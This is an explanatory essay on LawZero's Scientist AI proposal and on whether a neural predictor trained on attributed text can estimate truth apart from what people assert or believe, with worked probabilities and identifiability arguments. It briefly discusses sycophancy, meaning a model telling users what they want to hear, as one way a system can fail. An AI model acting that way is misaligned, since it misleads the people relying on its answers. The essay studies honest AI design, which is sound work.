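# Can a Learned World Model Keep What Text Asserts Apart from What Is True?

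## Recording who said what: the proposal to model truth and assertion separately

Most of what an AI system learns about the world comes from text that people wrote, and people write many false things. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are first trained to predict how a piece of text continues. Learning a common falsehood improves these predictions as much as learning a common truth does.

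Some researchers propose a different way to train on the same text. Their system would treat each sentence only as evidence that somebody wrote it, and would separately estimate the probability that the sentence is true. Nobody has yet settled whether a neural network trained this way would estimate truth or something easier to infer from the assertions alone.

Suppose that a hundred web pages contain a sentence beginning "Eating celery causes", and that eighty of them continue with "migraine". Given those three words, a model trained to continue text should put a probability of about 0.8 on "migraine". That is a correct forecast of what is written, but we can't conclude from it whether celery causes migraines. More training on the same pages would only bring the figure closer to 0.8.

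### Truth, assertion and the arithmetic between them

A *claim* is a statement about the world that is either true or false, such as "celery causes migraine". Its *truth variable*, T, equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An *assertion variable*, A, equals 1 if a given source asserts the claim, so each of the hundred pages has its own A. Anyone can check A by reading the page. T is a *latent variable*, which a model cannot observe directly and has to infer from the data.

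Inference starts from a *prior*, the probability of T before any page comes in. Say it is 0.1, because few foods cause migraine. One also needs to know how sources behave. Say a health writer asserts the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Now one writer asserts it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(T = 1 | A = 1) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

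The result, 0.25, is the *posterior*, the probability that follows from the prior and the data. A second writer who came to the view independently raises it to 0.5, and a third to 0.75, since each independent assertion triples the odds. But if the second and third writers copied the first without checking, their pages add no evidence and the posterior stays at 0.25.

The same three pages can therefore support different conclusions, depending on how they came to exist. A *world model* supplies that history. It is an account, usually causal, of which things influence which. A small one for celery would describe how the plant's chemistry affects patients' headaches, how the headaches affect what doctors notice, and how what doctors notice affects what people write and copy.

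One can do the calculation by hand for three writers, but exact calculation is infeasible with billions of records and unlimited possible claims. The proposal therefore uses an *amortized inference network*, a neural network trained once to return approximate posteriors for any query, instead of computing each one from scratch. A user could enter "celery causes migraine" and then "celery causes gout", and the same network would return an approximate probability for each without going back through the pages.

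### Scientist AI

The main proposal that relies on this separation is Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) first described it in general terms in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, as a world model that generates theories to explain data, joined to an inference machine that answers questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then gave definitions and requirements in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design has a data-preparation step and two learned components, a Predictor and an Explainer.

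#### From raw text to records

The preparation step, *contextualization*, converts raw text into records and marks each one as either a factual observation or a *communication act*, which records that a named source said something, along with the venue and date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's FAQ page, which claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The contextualized record is that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true even if the claim is false. The claim itself becomes a latent hypothesis, which Bengio and colleagues expect to end up with a negligible probability because it fits so badly with the rest of the data.

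In the notation above, the record fixes A = 1 and leaves T open. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, uses Ptolemy as an example. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is a fact that Ptolemy wrote that it does. The same conversion works for text that makes no claim. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is one or the other. The conversion also works for moral statements. Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist, but everyone can agree that a certain person said that torture is wrong.

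The other kind of record uses *factual syntax*, the plain wording "X is true" with no speaker attached. Among observed records, Bengio and colleagues reserve this syntax for direct measurements, the outputs of computations that have been run, and proven statements. They record everything else as a communication act by default, including published scientific theories, however strong the consensus behind them.

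That boundary looks less firm in the examples. The proposal's own example of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is neither an instrument reading nor a theorem. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements. In a 2026 interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested a rough first version whose verified facts would be things that 99.9% of people agree on. Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan", though he was responding to the suggestion as a whole.

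This shortcut is reasonable for a prototype, but it means that part of the factual data would come from *shared belief*, B, which is what a community believes about a claim. B and T agree about the Earth and the Sun, but on a question where nearly everyone is mistaken, the error would be marked as fact in the training data.

Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the benefit they hope for by imagining an Internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on this text would learn to repeat the claim, and each extra copy would make the error harder to correct. In contextualized data, each copy would instead be evidence about the people who write such claims.

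The labels alone do not guarantee this result. In the celery arithmetic, three assertions from supposedly independent writers raised the posterior from 0.1 to 0.75, even though each was properly attributed. To resist a flood of false assertions, the system must also find the explanation Bengio gave in the interview, that the people making them belong to a group that shares a false belief. This explanation fits better with everything else known about the planet.

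#### The Predictor

The Predictor, written Q, is the amortized inference network of the design. It takes a statement y and a context x, and returns a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1. The number should approximate the posterior

P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>),

where D<sub>n</sub> is the set of n contextualized records and P<sub>0</sub> is the prior. This prior covers whole causal models of the world, each a set of equations for how some variables determine others, and the authors suggest that it should favour models with short descriptions. LawZero's example of a query is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an illustrative output of 0.05. That figure is meant as the chance of rain. A language model's probability for the same string of words would concern how likely somebody is to write it.

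The two syntaxes name different variables, so a user can ask the Predictor about the same content in two ways. "Celery causes migraine" is a query about T, and "A health magazine stated in 2019 that celery causes migraine" is a query about A. The Predictor could correctly give the first a probability of 0.25 and the second a probability near 1. Factual syntax in a query only marks the variable as one about the world. It does not imply that anyone has verified the claim, and a user can also use it for a hypothesis that nobody will ever check.

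#### The Explainer

Bengio and colleagues compare a single pass through the Predictor to quick intuition, which can be incoherent on unfamiliar questions. The Explainer, a second trained component, adds a slower route by proposing a small set of latent statements that might account for a record. For the celery article, these could include "celery causes migraine", "the author sells a celery-free diet" and "the author copied the claim from another site". The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns their probabilities. The system can then draw several sets, work out the prediction under each, and average the results.

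With a single latent variable the calculation is short. Suppose one writer has already asserted the claim, so that T = 1 has probability 0.25, and the question is whether a second, independent writer will assert it as well. In about a quarter of the draws T is 1 and the chance of an assertion is 0.6. In the rest T is 0 and the chance is 0.2. The average is

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30,

up from 0.24 before the first writer came along. In this way a guess about the world improves a forecast about what people write.

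Whenever a record is a communication act asserting X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the latent statements it proposes. Without this rule, the Predictor might get very little practice with factual syntax outside mathematics and the measured sciences. Bengio pointed out in the interview that testimony is usually the only evidence available in history, psychology, or questions about what people want, and that much of it is contradictory. The rule makes the network assign a probability to the underlying claim even in these areas. Because that probability is used to explain the record, training can adjust it.

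Training can adjust it without checking it. In the celery example, training can compare the forecast of 0.30 with what the second writer published. If the data include no trial of celery, training can't compare the 0.25 with the facts about celery.

### What exists so far

Bengio and colleagues specify the requirements that contextualization must meet but give no complete algorithm for it, although every later step depends on it. They acknowledge that a real contextualizer would sometimes mislabel records, and they want the system to respond by becoming less certain or withholding an answer. They also have not tested the premise that factual syntax will keep its intended meaning in fields where nearly all the data are testimony.

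A builder also can't simply start from an existing language model, because the Predictor must train only on contextualized data, and a pretrained language model has already absorbed an enormous amount of text without that marking. According to the proposal, there is still some value in training such a model further on contextualized data, as an experiment that could show whether honesty and reasoning improve. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero meant to try both fine-tuning existing models and training small ones from scratch, the latter with fewer than about ten billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a network). Bengio conceded that an early "scrappy" version would probably not satisfy the conditions of the mathematics.

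In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three works: the 2025 paper, the non-technical overview, and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. None presents a working Predictor or contextualization tool. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article of 10 November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, the case for modeling truth and assertion separately rests on argument and on experiments with other kinds of model.

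### Where the variable gets its meaning

In the celery arithmetic, we fixed the meaning of T by stipulating that writers assert the claim with probability 0.6 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false. The Predictor isn't given such probabilities, so it has to infer both how reliable the sources are and which claims are true at once, from records that are mostly assertions.

Machine learning usually fixes the meaning of a variable with labelled examples. For example, a network shown enough pictures marked "cat" learns an output that tracks cats. Most claims worth asking about have no such labels. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio proposes that each variable instead take its meaning from the text that names it. The words "celery causes migraine" are the same whether they stand alone or appear in a report of what a magazine printed,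 and Bengio and colleagues expect a single shared representation of them to be the most efficient one for a network to learn. They also argue that one fact can explain what many authors wrote in many languages, whereas a model without that fact has to account for each assertion separately.

These are sensible reasons to expect success, though the authors acknowledge that they are assumptions. They propose tests for any system that is built, including pairs of queries that differ only in syntax and checks on how it handles paraphrases and contradictions. They also accept that surface wording can't determine what a latent variable means, and rely on the wider pattern of evidence instead. That pattern may not be enough. A variable that held the probability that well-informed people would assert X could have the same name and give similar values on most claims, but it would be wrong exactly where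 informed opinion is wrong. Training determines what the variable tracks, so naming it "X is true" doesn't ensure that it means X is true.

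## Three ways a truth variable can fail to mean truth

*Truth–assertion collapse* occurs when the variable named as truth does not track truth separately from what people say or believe. Its three forms are copying, disuse and belief-tracking.

*Copying* means that T takes its value from A. A network that copies gives "celery causes migraine" a high probability because a magazine printed it. Ordinary language models already do something similar when they answer questions about documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a case of "attribution drift" in which a model presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers.

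*Disuse* means that T stays at its prior whatever the records contain. This can happen because the Explainer must list "X is true" but the Predictor doesn't have to use it. In the celery example, a network could learn that writers assert the claim with probability 0.24 whether or not it is true, instead of 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. T then has no effect on the text the network predicts, and Bayes' rule gives 0.1 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.1, which is the prior. Machine-learning researchers call this posterior collapse. The network can still predict text just as well, because it can learn directly that one assertion makes another more likely.

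*Belief-tracking* means that T follows shared belief, B. The probability the network gives for "X is true" is the probability that people believe X, or would say X if asked. In the literature on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned, a close relative of this is called a "human simulator". Belief-tracking differs from copying because people believe many things they never write down, and write many things they don't believe.

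### Four claims, with numbers

The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Every claim has a prior of 0.30. The copying column gives the share of texts on the subject that state the claim, and the belief-tracking column gives the share of people with an opinion who would agree with it.

| Claim | Sound posterior | Copying | Disuse | Belief-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported measurement: "Gallium melts at about 30 °C" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
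| Widely repeated misconception: "The naked eye can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon" | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Openly labelled fiction: "A wardrobe in England leads to Narnia" | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| True fact seldom stated: "Napoleon had kneecaps" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

We calculate the sound posterior for the Great Wall claim in two steps. The prior odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. Suppose the many pages repeating the claim mostly copy one another, so that together they count as one independent writer and triple the odds to 1.29, a probability of 0.56. Other records, about eyesight and distance, are evidence against the claim. The eye resolves details of about a sixtieth of a degree, which is more than 100 km at the Moon's distance, and the wall is mostly less than 10 m wide. If we count this evidence as 60 times more likely when the claim is false, the odds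 fall to 0.021 and the probability to 0.02.

The gallium row reveals only disuse, because every other column there is close to 1. Copying shows up in the Narnia row, where it is far too high, and in the kneecap row, where it is far too low. (A network could fail on Narnia even with good labels. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that training a model on documents openly marked as false can still raise its belief in them.) Belief-tracking is within 0.02 of the sound posterior in every row except the Great Wall.

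Even that row may not catch a network that tracks the beliefs of well-informed people. A tester can only include a misconception that somebody has already corrected, and the Great Wall one now appears in many lists of popular errors, so such a network would get all four rows right. Training on text wouldn't reliably correct the network either, because people write what they believe. If a model already uses a writer's beliefs to predict what the writer will say, also using the truth improves the prediction little.

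To expose this version, a tester needs a claim on which informed opinion was wrong. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but researchers later traced most ulcers to a bacterium. Suppose a Predictor trained only on records up to 1980 gives the bacterial explanation a probability of 0.03. It might be tracking medical opinion, or 0.03 might be what the evidence in 1980 supported. To tell which, the tester would have to know the sound posterior for that year as well as the truth, and the posterior is much harder to establish.

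### Trust, error, lies and flattery

T and A should often nearly agree. Suppose a reference handbook prints a given melting point with probability 0.999 if it is right and 0.001 if it is wrong. With a prior of 0.30, the posterior after reading the handbook is 0.998. A copying network would give almost the same number, so we can't use agreement on this query to distinguish justified trust from collapse. We can distinguish them by adding to the context that the typesetter filled in that page at random. The handbook's figure is then no longer evidence, so a sound posterior falls back to 0.30, while a copying network would stay near 1.

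A false record in the data is not collapse either. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates four parts of a speaker's situation: the state of the world, the speaker's evidence, the speaker's belief, and whether the speaker is asserting a sentence or only reading it aloud. Someone who is honestly mistaken asserts a false belief, a liar asserts something they believe is false, and someone reading aloud from a worksheet asserts nothing. A sound Predictor could give the claim the same low probability in all three cases and explain the words differently in each.

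Existing models can partly do this. Zheng and colleagues gave 12 of them sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which sound absurd as sincere assertions. When the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet, the models accepted such sentences 53 percentage points more often with reasoning on and 40 points more often with it off. But the models seemed to apply a memorized rule about this well-known paradox instead of working out what the speaker believed. A test built on famous misconceptions carries the same risk, since the answers may be in the network's training data.

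The Predictor can also make errors of its own without being flawed. For example, it may give 0.25 to a claim that turns out to be true, since about a quarter of the claims that receive 0.25 should be true.

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so a sycophantic answer changes with the user. LawZero argues that the Predictor would have no incentive for it, because training never rewards an answer for pleasing anyone. Even if that is right, collapse is still possible, because a network can learn the wrong variable without being rewarded for approval. It would then give every user the same wrong answer.

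### A wrong target or a poor approximation

Each form of collapse can arise in two places, and the remedies differ. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the Predictor Q from the exact posterior P<sub>n</sub>, which is its training target, and both of these from P\*, the unknown true distribution behind the world and the data. For a single claim, we can split the Predictor's error into two parts:

Q − T = (Q − P<sub>n</sub>) + (P<sub>n</sub> − T).

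In the Great Wall example, T = 0. If Q returns 0.92 and the data include the records on eyesight and distance, P<sub>n</sub> is 0.02, so nearly all of the error is in the first bracket. The exact posterior separates truth from assertion, but the network has not learned to do so. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when Q equals P<sub>n</sub> on every query, so this mistake would make the loss nonzero. A bigger network or longer training could reduce the mistake, at least in principle.

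Now suppose that the data contain only assertions, and that the prior favours world models in which writers check things for themselves. Three writers repeat the claim. The exact calculation treats them as independent and multiplies the odds by 27, from 0.43 to 11.6, which gives P<sub>n</sub> = 0.92. The network matches this target exactly, so its loss on the query is zero, but the answer is still wrong. Only different data or a different prior would change the answer, because more computation would produce the same result.

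Bengio and colleagues accept that P<sub>n</sub> can be mistaken because of insufficient data, a bad prior or a class of models that leaves out the right one. They argue that Q approaches P<sub>n</sub> as computation grows, but not that P<sub>n</sub> approaches the truth about every claim. They also ask that a Predictor not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data warrant it, a condition they call *semantic coverage*. If the records fit two readings of "X is true" equally well, and one gives a probability of 0.02 while the other gives 0.92, the average is 0.47, so the user sees doubt instead of a confident falsehood. This protection fails if the wrong reading fits the records better.

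The split also matters for disuse. When no record bears on a claim, even indirectly, the exact posterior equals the prior, so a network that returns the prior is correct. Disuse is a fault of the network only when the data carry information about T.

Someone who sees the output 0.92 can't tell which bracket the error is in, because nobody can compute P<sub>n</sub> for a model of the whole world. For an artificial world with a few dozen claims and sources, a computer could calculate this exact posterior by enumerating every possibility, then compare it with a trained network's output.

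### The tests LawZero proposes

Bengio and colleagues propose tests to check the design's assumptions about meaning. LawZero's research page listed no run of these tests in late November 2026, and a full run would need a working Predictor. Other researchers have run similar tests on ordinary language models, but those models were never trained on contextualized data, so the results mostly show how such tests behave.

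**Minimal pairs.** A minimal pair puts one claim in factual and in "said" syntax, like the two celery queries earlier. This test would quickly reveal copying, because the two answers would move together on claims like the one about Narnia. A variable that tracks belief would pass, since what people believe also differs from what one magazine printed. A harder pair would set "X is true" beside "most experts believe X", using claims for which the two answers should differ.

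The closest existing experiment is in Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). They gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", using 500 true statements, 500 false ones and 18 ways of expressing the belief. The right answer is always yes. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower on false statements than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher on false statements. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) had already found that GPT-4 and other models had trouble acknowledging a user's belief when it contradicted what the models had learned in training.

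In these cases the truth of the claim influenced answers about belief, which is the reverse of copying. It isn't sycophancy either, because the models were overriding the user. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to fact-check, accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and similar verbs. The models could often distinguish what the user believed from what was true, but had answered the wrong question. A Predictor that failed a minimal pair might likewise have a sound truth variable and be misinterpreting the query.

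**Paraphrase and translation.** A truth variable should give "Celery causes migraine" the same probability when the claim is reworded or translated. A test of this could follow *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which scores statements after openings such as "The following statement is factually true" and their "factually false" counterparts, with five English wordings of each. Some variation is only noise, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) shows how to separate inconsistency caused by rewording from inconsistency that persists.

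Stable answers prove little, however, because a variable stuck at its prior doesn't change with the wording either. Translation can also help show whether a network tracks a community's beliefs instead of the truth, because communities that speak different languages sometimes believe different things. For example, many South Koreans have believed that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can kill. A network that tracked the beliefs of people who speak the query's language might give this claim a higher probability in Korean than in English. Translation would not expose an error that both communities share.

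**Contradiction and entailment.** The probabilities of X and "not X" should add up to 1, and if X entails Y, then Y should be at least as probable as X. A disused variable can pass this test too. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tests one model on questions with three possible labels, notes that a system could satisfy every identity in the test without conveying any information, by answering 1/3 to every single-label question and 2/3 to every complement. A network can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to collapse. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that when a question was negated, models changed an originally correct answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases.

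Checking entailments can sometimes reveal that a variable tracks what people believe instead of what is true, because people's beliefs are sometimes inconsistent. Someone who thinks the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and who knows its width, is committed to believing that an eye can pick out something 10 m wide from 384,000 km away. Few people would accept that if asked directly. If a network assigned 0.92 to the first belief and 0.05 to its consequence, the two values would conflict, though the entailment rule doesn't determine which one to change.

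Bengio and colleagues also suggest reading samples from the Explainer and comparing factual and "said" queries about the same claim across contexts. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, using consistency across contexts as a measure of credibility. A belief that everyone shares would score well on this measure even if it were false.

**Domains seen mostly as testimony.** The last proposal is to use factual syntax for kinds of statements that appeared in training mostly as things people said. Such domains often have no answer key. A builder could create one by choosing a well-measured field, such as nutrition, and training on what people wrote about food but not on the measurements. Comparing the Predictor's answers with the hidden measurements would then show whether the answers followed the truth, the writers or neither. The comparison could also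 expose belief-tracking, but only where the measurements contradict what well-informed people had written.

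## Whether assertions alone determine which claims are true

If two worlds with different facts produced exactly the same text, a Predictor could not tell which claims are true, even if it trained on unlimited text and matched the exact posterior on every query.

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) gives the strict definition, which requires any two different settings of the unknown quantities to lead to different probabilities for the data. When two settings lead to the same probabilities, more data can't distinguish them, because every possible dataset is equally likely under both.

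### From one source to three

Imagine a list of several thousand claims of the form "food F causes migraine", and a source that asserts some of them. Let π be the share of the claims that are true, a the probability that the source asserts a true claim, and b the probability that it asserts a false one. We can observe only how often it asserts a claim at all:

P(A = 1) = πa + (1 − π)b.

This is one equation with three unknowns. A source that asserts 30% of the claims may be infallible, with 30% of the claims true (π = 0.3, a = 1, b = 0). It may also resemble the health writers in the celery example, with 25% of the claims true (π = 0.25, a = 0.6, b = 0.2). Or it may pick claims at random, in which case π could be anything.

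A second source has its own a and b, so there are now five unknowns. Each claim falls into one of four groups, depending on whether both sources assert it, only the first, only the second, or neither. The shares of claims in these groups add up to 1, so they give only three independent equations. Suppose the shares are 34%, 16%, 16% and 34%. Exactly these shares would result if half the claims were true and each source were right 80% of the time. They would also result if half were true, the first source were always right, and the second were right 68% of the time.

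A third source can settle the matter if all three err independently, meaning that, for true and false claims alike, one source is no more or less likely to err when another does. Suppose the third source is right 80% of the time. If the first two are equally accurate, it agrees with each of them on 68% of the claims. If the first is always right, it agrees with the first on 80% and with the second on only 61%. Three sources produce eight possible patterns of assertion, whose frequencies sum to 1, so they give seven equations for seven unknowns.

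Having at least as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues describe a model with 14 unknowns and 15 equations that still has infinitely many solutions, because some of the equations repeat information in the others. For three sources, the guarantee comes from Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem. For each source, we write a table with one row for each class of claim, here (a, 1 − a) for true claims and (b, 1 − b) for false ones. The table's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. With r classes, the solution is unique, apart from the names of the classes, if the three ranks add up to at least 2r + 2. Each table here has rank 2 whenever a differs from b, so three sources reach the total of 6 required for two classes.

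Allman and colleagues call this kind of result *generic* identifiability. It holds for all but some exceptional settings, and a setting drawn at random has probability zero of being one of them. One exception is a source with a = b, which asserts true and false claims equally often and so provides no information about which are true.

Identifying the sources' error rates still leaves some claims uncertain. If half the claims are true and three independent sources are each right 80% of the time, a claim that all three assert is true with probability 64/65, or about 0.98. The Dawid–Skene method for combining labels from unreliable annotators also assumes independence, which fails when sources copy one another.

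The records still don't determine which class contains the true claims. If we call every true claim false and every false claim true, and exchange a and b for each source, the predicted frequencies stay the same. For example, three sources that are right 80% of the time produce the same records as three that are wrong 80% of the time. This swap would reverse every answer here, although statisticians usually regard it as harmless. We can rule it out by assuming that sources do better than chance, meaning that a is greater than b. We need to assume this of only one source, because how often the others agree with it shows whether they also do better than chance. The assumption is reasonable for most subjects, but it has to come from outside the records.

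### Truth or the community's answer key

Kruskal's theorem lets us recover two classes of claims within which the sources are independent, but it does not establish that one class is true and the other false. In anthropology, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) used similar mathematics in *Culture as Consensus* to recover a culture's shared beliefs about a subject, rather than the truth about it. They assumed that the researcher knows neither the right answers nor which informants are well informed. They estimated each informant's knowledge from how often informants agreed with one another, then gave more weight to the more knowledgeable ones. In familiar domains, the method gave good results with as few as four informants.

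The method's first assumption, called "common truth", requires only that one answer key applies to everyone in the sample, "whatever the cultural reality is". If a village teaches all its children that a disease is contagious when it is not, the method returns "contagious" with high confidence. That answer is correct for an anthropologist studying what the village believes (B), but wrong for a system meant to determine what is true (T). The agreement among informants would look the same if the disease really were contagious.

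Suppose, then, that truth affects what people write only through what their community believes. We can draw this as a chain, T → B → A, in which the facts influence shared belief and shared belief influences assertions. For n writers who express the belief independently, the probability of their assertions is

P(A₁, …, Aₙ) = Σ<sub>B</sub> Σ<sub>T</sub> P(B) P(T | B) P(A₁ | B) … P(Aₙ | B).

For each value of B, the two values of P(T | B) add up to 1, so the sum over T drops out:

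P(A₁, …, Aₙ) = Σ<sub>B</sub> P(B) P(A₁ | B) … P(Aₙ | B).

The second line is the *likelihood*, the probability of the data under given settings. Data can change a posterior only through the likelihood, and P(T | B), the probability that a claim is true given what the community believes, does not appear in it.

For example, suppose the community believes 60% of the claims on a list, so P(B = 1) = 0.6. A writer asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if the community believes it and 0.2 otherwise. In one world, belief usually matches truth, so a claim is true with probability 0.95 if the community believes it and 0.05 if it does not. In another world, belief is unrelated to truth, and both probabilities are 0.5.

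| | Belief tracks truth | Belief unrelated to truth |
|---|---|---|
| One writer asserts a claim | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Two writers both assert it | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| Three writers all assert it | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| Share of all claims that are true | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Posterior for a claim that all three assert | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The columns match in the first three rows, and would also match in the frequency of any other pattern of assertions from any number of writers. With three writers we can identify P(B) and the two assertion rates, but even with a million we could not determine which column we are in.

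Bayes' rule still gives an answer. If the prior gives each world a probability of one half, the posterior for a claim that three writers assert is about 0.72, the average of 0.94 and 0.50. More assertions raise it to at most 0.725. The prior might also link P(T | B) to things we can observe in text, for example by assuming that communities whose members argue a lot are usually right. Text would then change the answer, but only because of an assumption that nobody had tested against the facts.

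Even in the better world, adding more writers cannot raise the posterior above 0.95. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a similar result about trials. The classical jury theorem implies that the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches 1 as the jury grows, but it requires the jurors' votes to be independent given the defendant's guilt or innocence. Real jurors all see the same evidence. Dietrich and List showed that in this case the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the standard of proof is higher than that probability, a jury of any size will fail to meet it.

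Generic identifiability does not solve the problem, because it allows exceptions and the chain is one of them. If we treat each combination of T and B as its own class, there are four classes, and a corollary in Allman and colleagues' paper implies that five independent yes-or-no sources are generically enough to identify them. Those sources supply 31 equations for 23 unknowns. In the chain, however, true and false claims that people believe lead to exactly the same assertions, so we can move probability from one class to the other without changing the data. We can't dismiss this exception as having zero probability, because a prior over causal models can give the chain a positive probability. There is some reason for a prior that favours short descriptions to do so, since the chain needs no arrow from T to A.

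The data might also fall just short of the exception. Suppose writers assert a believed claim with probability 0.901 if it is true and 0.899 if it is false. Truth is then identifiable in principle, but we would need roughly 350,000 assertions about each kind of claim to detect the difference reliably even if we already knew which claims were true, and more if we did not.

Bengio and colleagues argue that one fact can explain what many authors wrote. One shared belief can explain it equally well, so their argument does not rule out the chain. They add that states of the world generally cause human beliefs, but the table shows that the text would be the same if beliefs were unrelated to the facts. B even fits their definition of a factual variable, which covers any property of the world that is not a communication act and so includes what people believe.

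### Several communities

The chain has one shared belief, but people belong to many communities. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) studies the same structure with computer programs in place of writers. In its model, the true label influences several hidden "teachers", and each program's output depends on only one teacher. One of the paper's datasets came from a contest to detect mutations in DNA, with more than 100 programs and 100,000 cases. After the organizers released the correct answers for part of the data, Jaffe and colleagues found groups of programs whose errors were strongly correlated, so agreement within such a group is not good evidence of accuracy. Particle physicists face the same problem when they combine programs that look for unusual collisions, and *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models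 for New Physics Searches* (2026) adopts the same three-layer model.

Jaffe and colleagues note that their model is not identifiable in general. If all the programs follow one teacher, the data fit equally well whether that teacher is always right or sometimes wrong. With three or more teachers whose errors are independent, we can treat each teacher as a source and apply the earlier count of seven equations for seven unknowns.

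By the same reasoning, we could estimate how often each of three communities is right if they formed their beliefs independently. Their independence would have to extend beyond what they read. People in many cultures with little contact concluded that the Sun moves around the Earth, because that is how it looks from the ground. This shared misleading appearance plays the same role as the shared evidence in Dietrich and List's juries.

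### How truth could bypass shared belief

In the chain, the facts affect what people write only through what the community believes. This assumption is too strict for most subjects. A doctor who sees bacteria in a stomach sample may report them even if every colleague blames acid. If we knew which writers had checked for themselves, we could tell the two worlds in the table apart, because accurate checkers would agree with the community on 95% of claims in one world and 50% in the other.

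A model trained on text would have to work out who the checkers are. A group that contradicts the community on half of all claims might be careful investigators or cranks. The group and the community are only two sources, and they give three equations for five unknowns, which is too few to tell which it is. A third group, independent of both, could settle the question.

Many claims also lack a long list of similar claims from which to learn the sources' error rates. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, showed that private evidence may not be enough to settle such claims. They built idealized versions of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In both, two-thirds of respondents vote yes with confidence 2/3, and the rest vote no with confidence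 5/6. The questions differ in what respondents expected beforehand and in how many would have voted yes had the answer been different. Votes and confidences don't show either difference, so no method that uses only this information can get both questions right.

Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, found a still stronger limit. They considered many experts with independent private evidence and an outsider who sees the experts' probabilities but does not know their shared prior. As the number of experts grows, no way of combining the forecasts has a better worst-case guarantee than ignoring them and answering 0.5. The result covers a single round of forecasts, and an outsider who could check past forecasts against outcomes might do much better.

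Prelec and colleagues propose asking each respondent to predict how others will vote, and choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of people say yes when the correct answer is no, and 90% say yes when it is yes. Respondents who know these rates but not the answer predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If the correct answer is no, only 60% say yes, which is less than predicted, so the rule correctly chooses no. On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

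Text sometimes includes predictions about what other people believe, as when someone writes that most people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. These predictions are much less systematic than a survey, but they are testimony that a simple count of assertions would miss. They can't correct an error that comes from the evidence itself. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. In 1980, for example, few doctors could have predicted that their colleagues would underrate the bacterial explanation of ulcers, because few had evidence for that explanation.

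Agreement between sources with opposed interests guards against lies more than against mistakes. If a celery growers' association and a company selling a celery-free diet both say that celery is harmless, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two growers, because they are unlikely to share a motive for saying so and the diet company is speaking against its own interest. But rivals can still make the same mistake. Two competing makers of antacids in 1980 would have had good reason to expose each other's false claims, yet both could have sincerely believed that acid caused ulcers.

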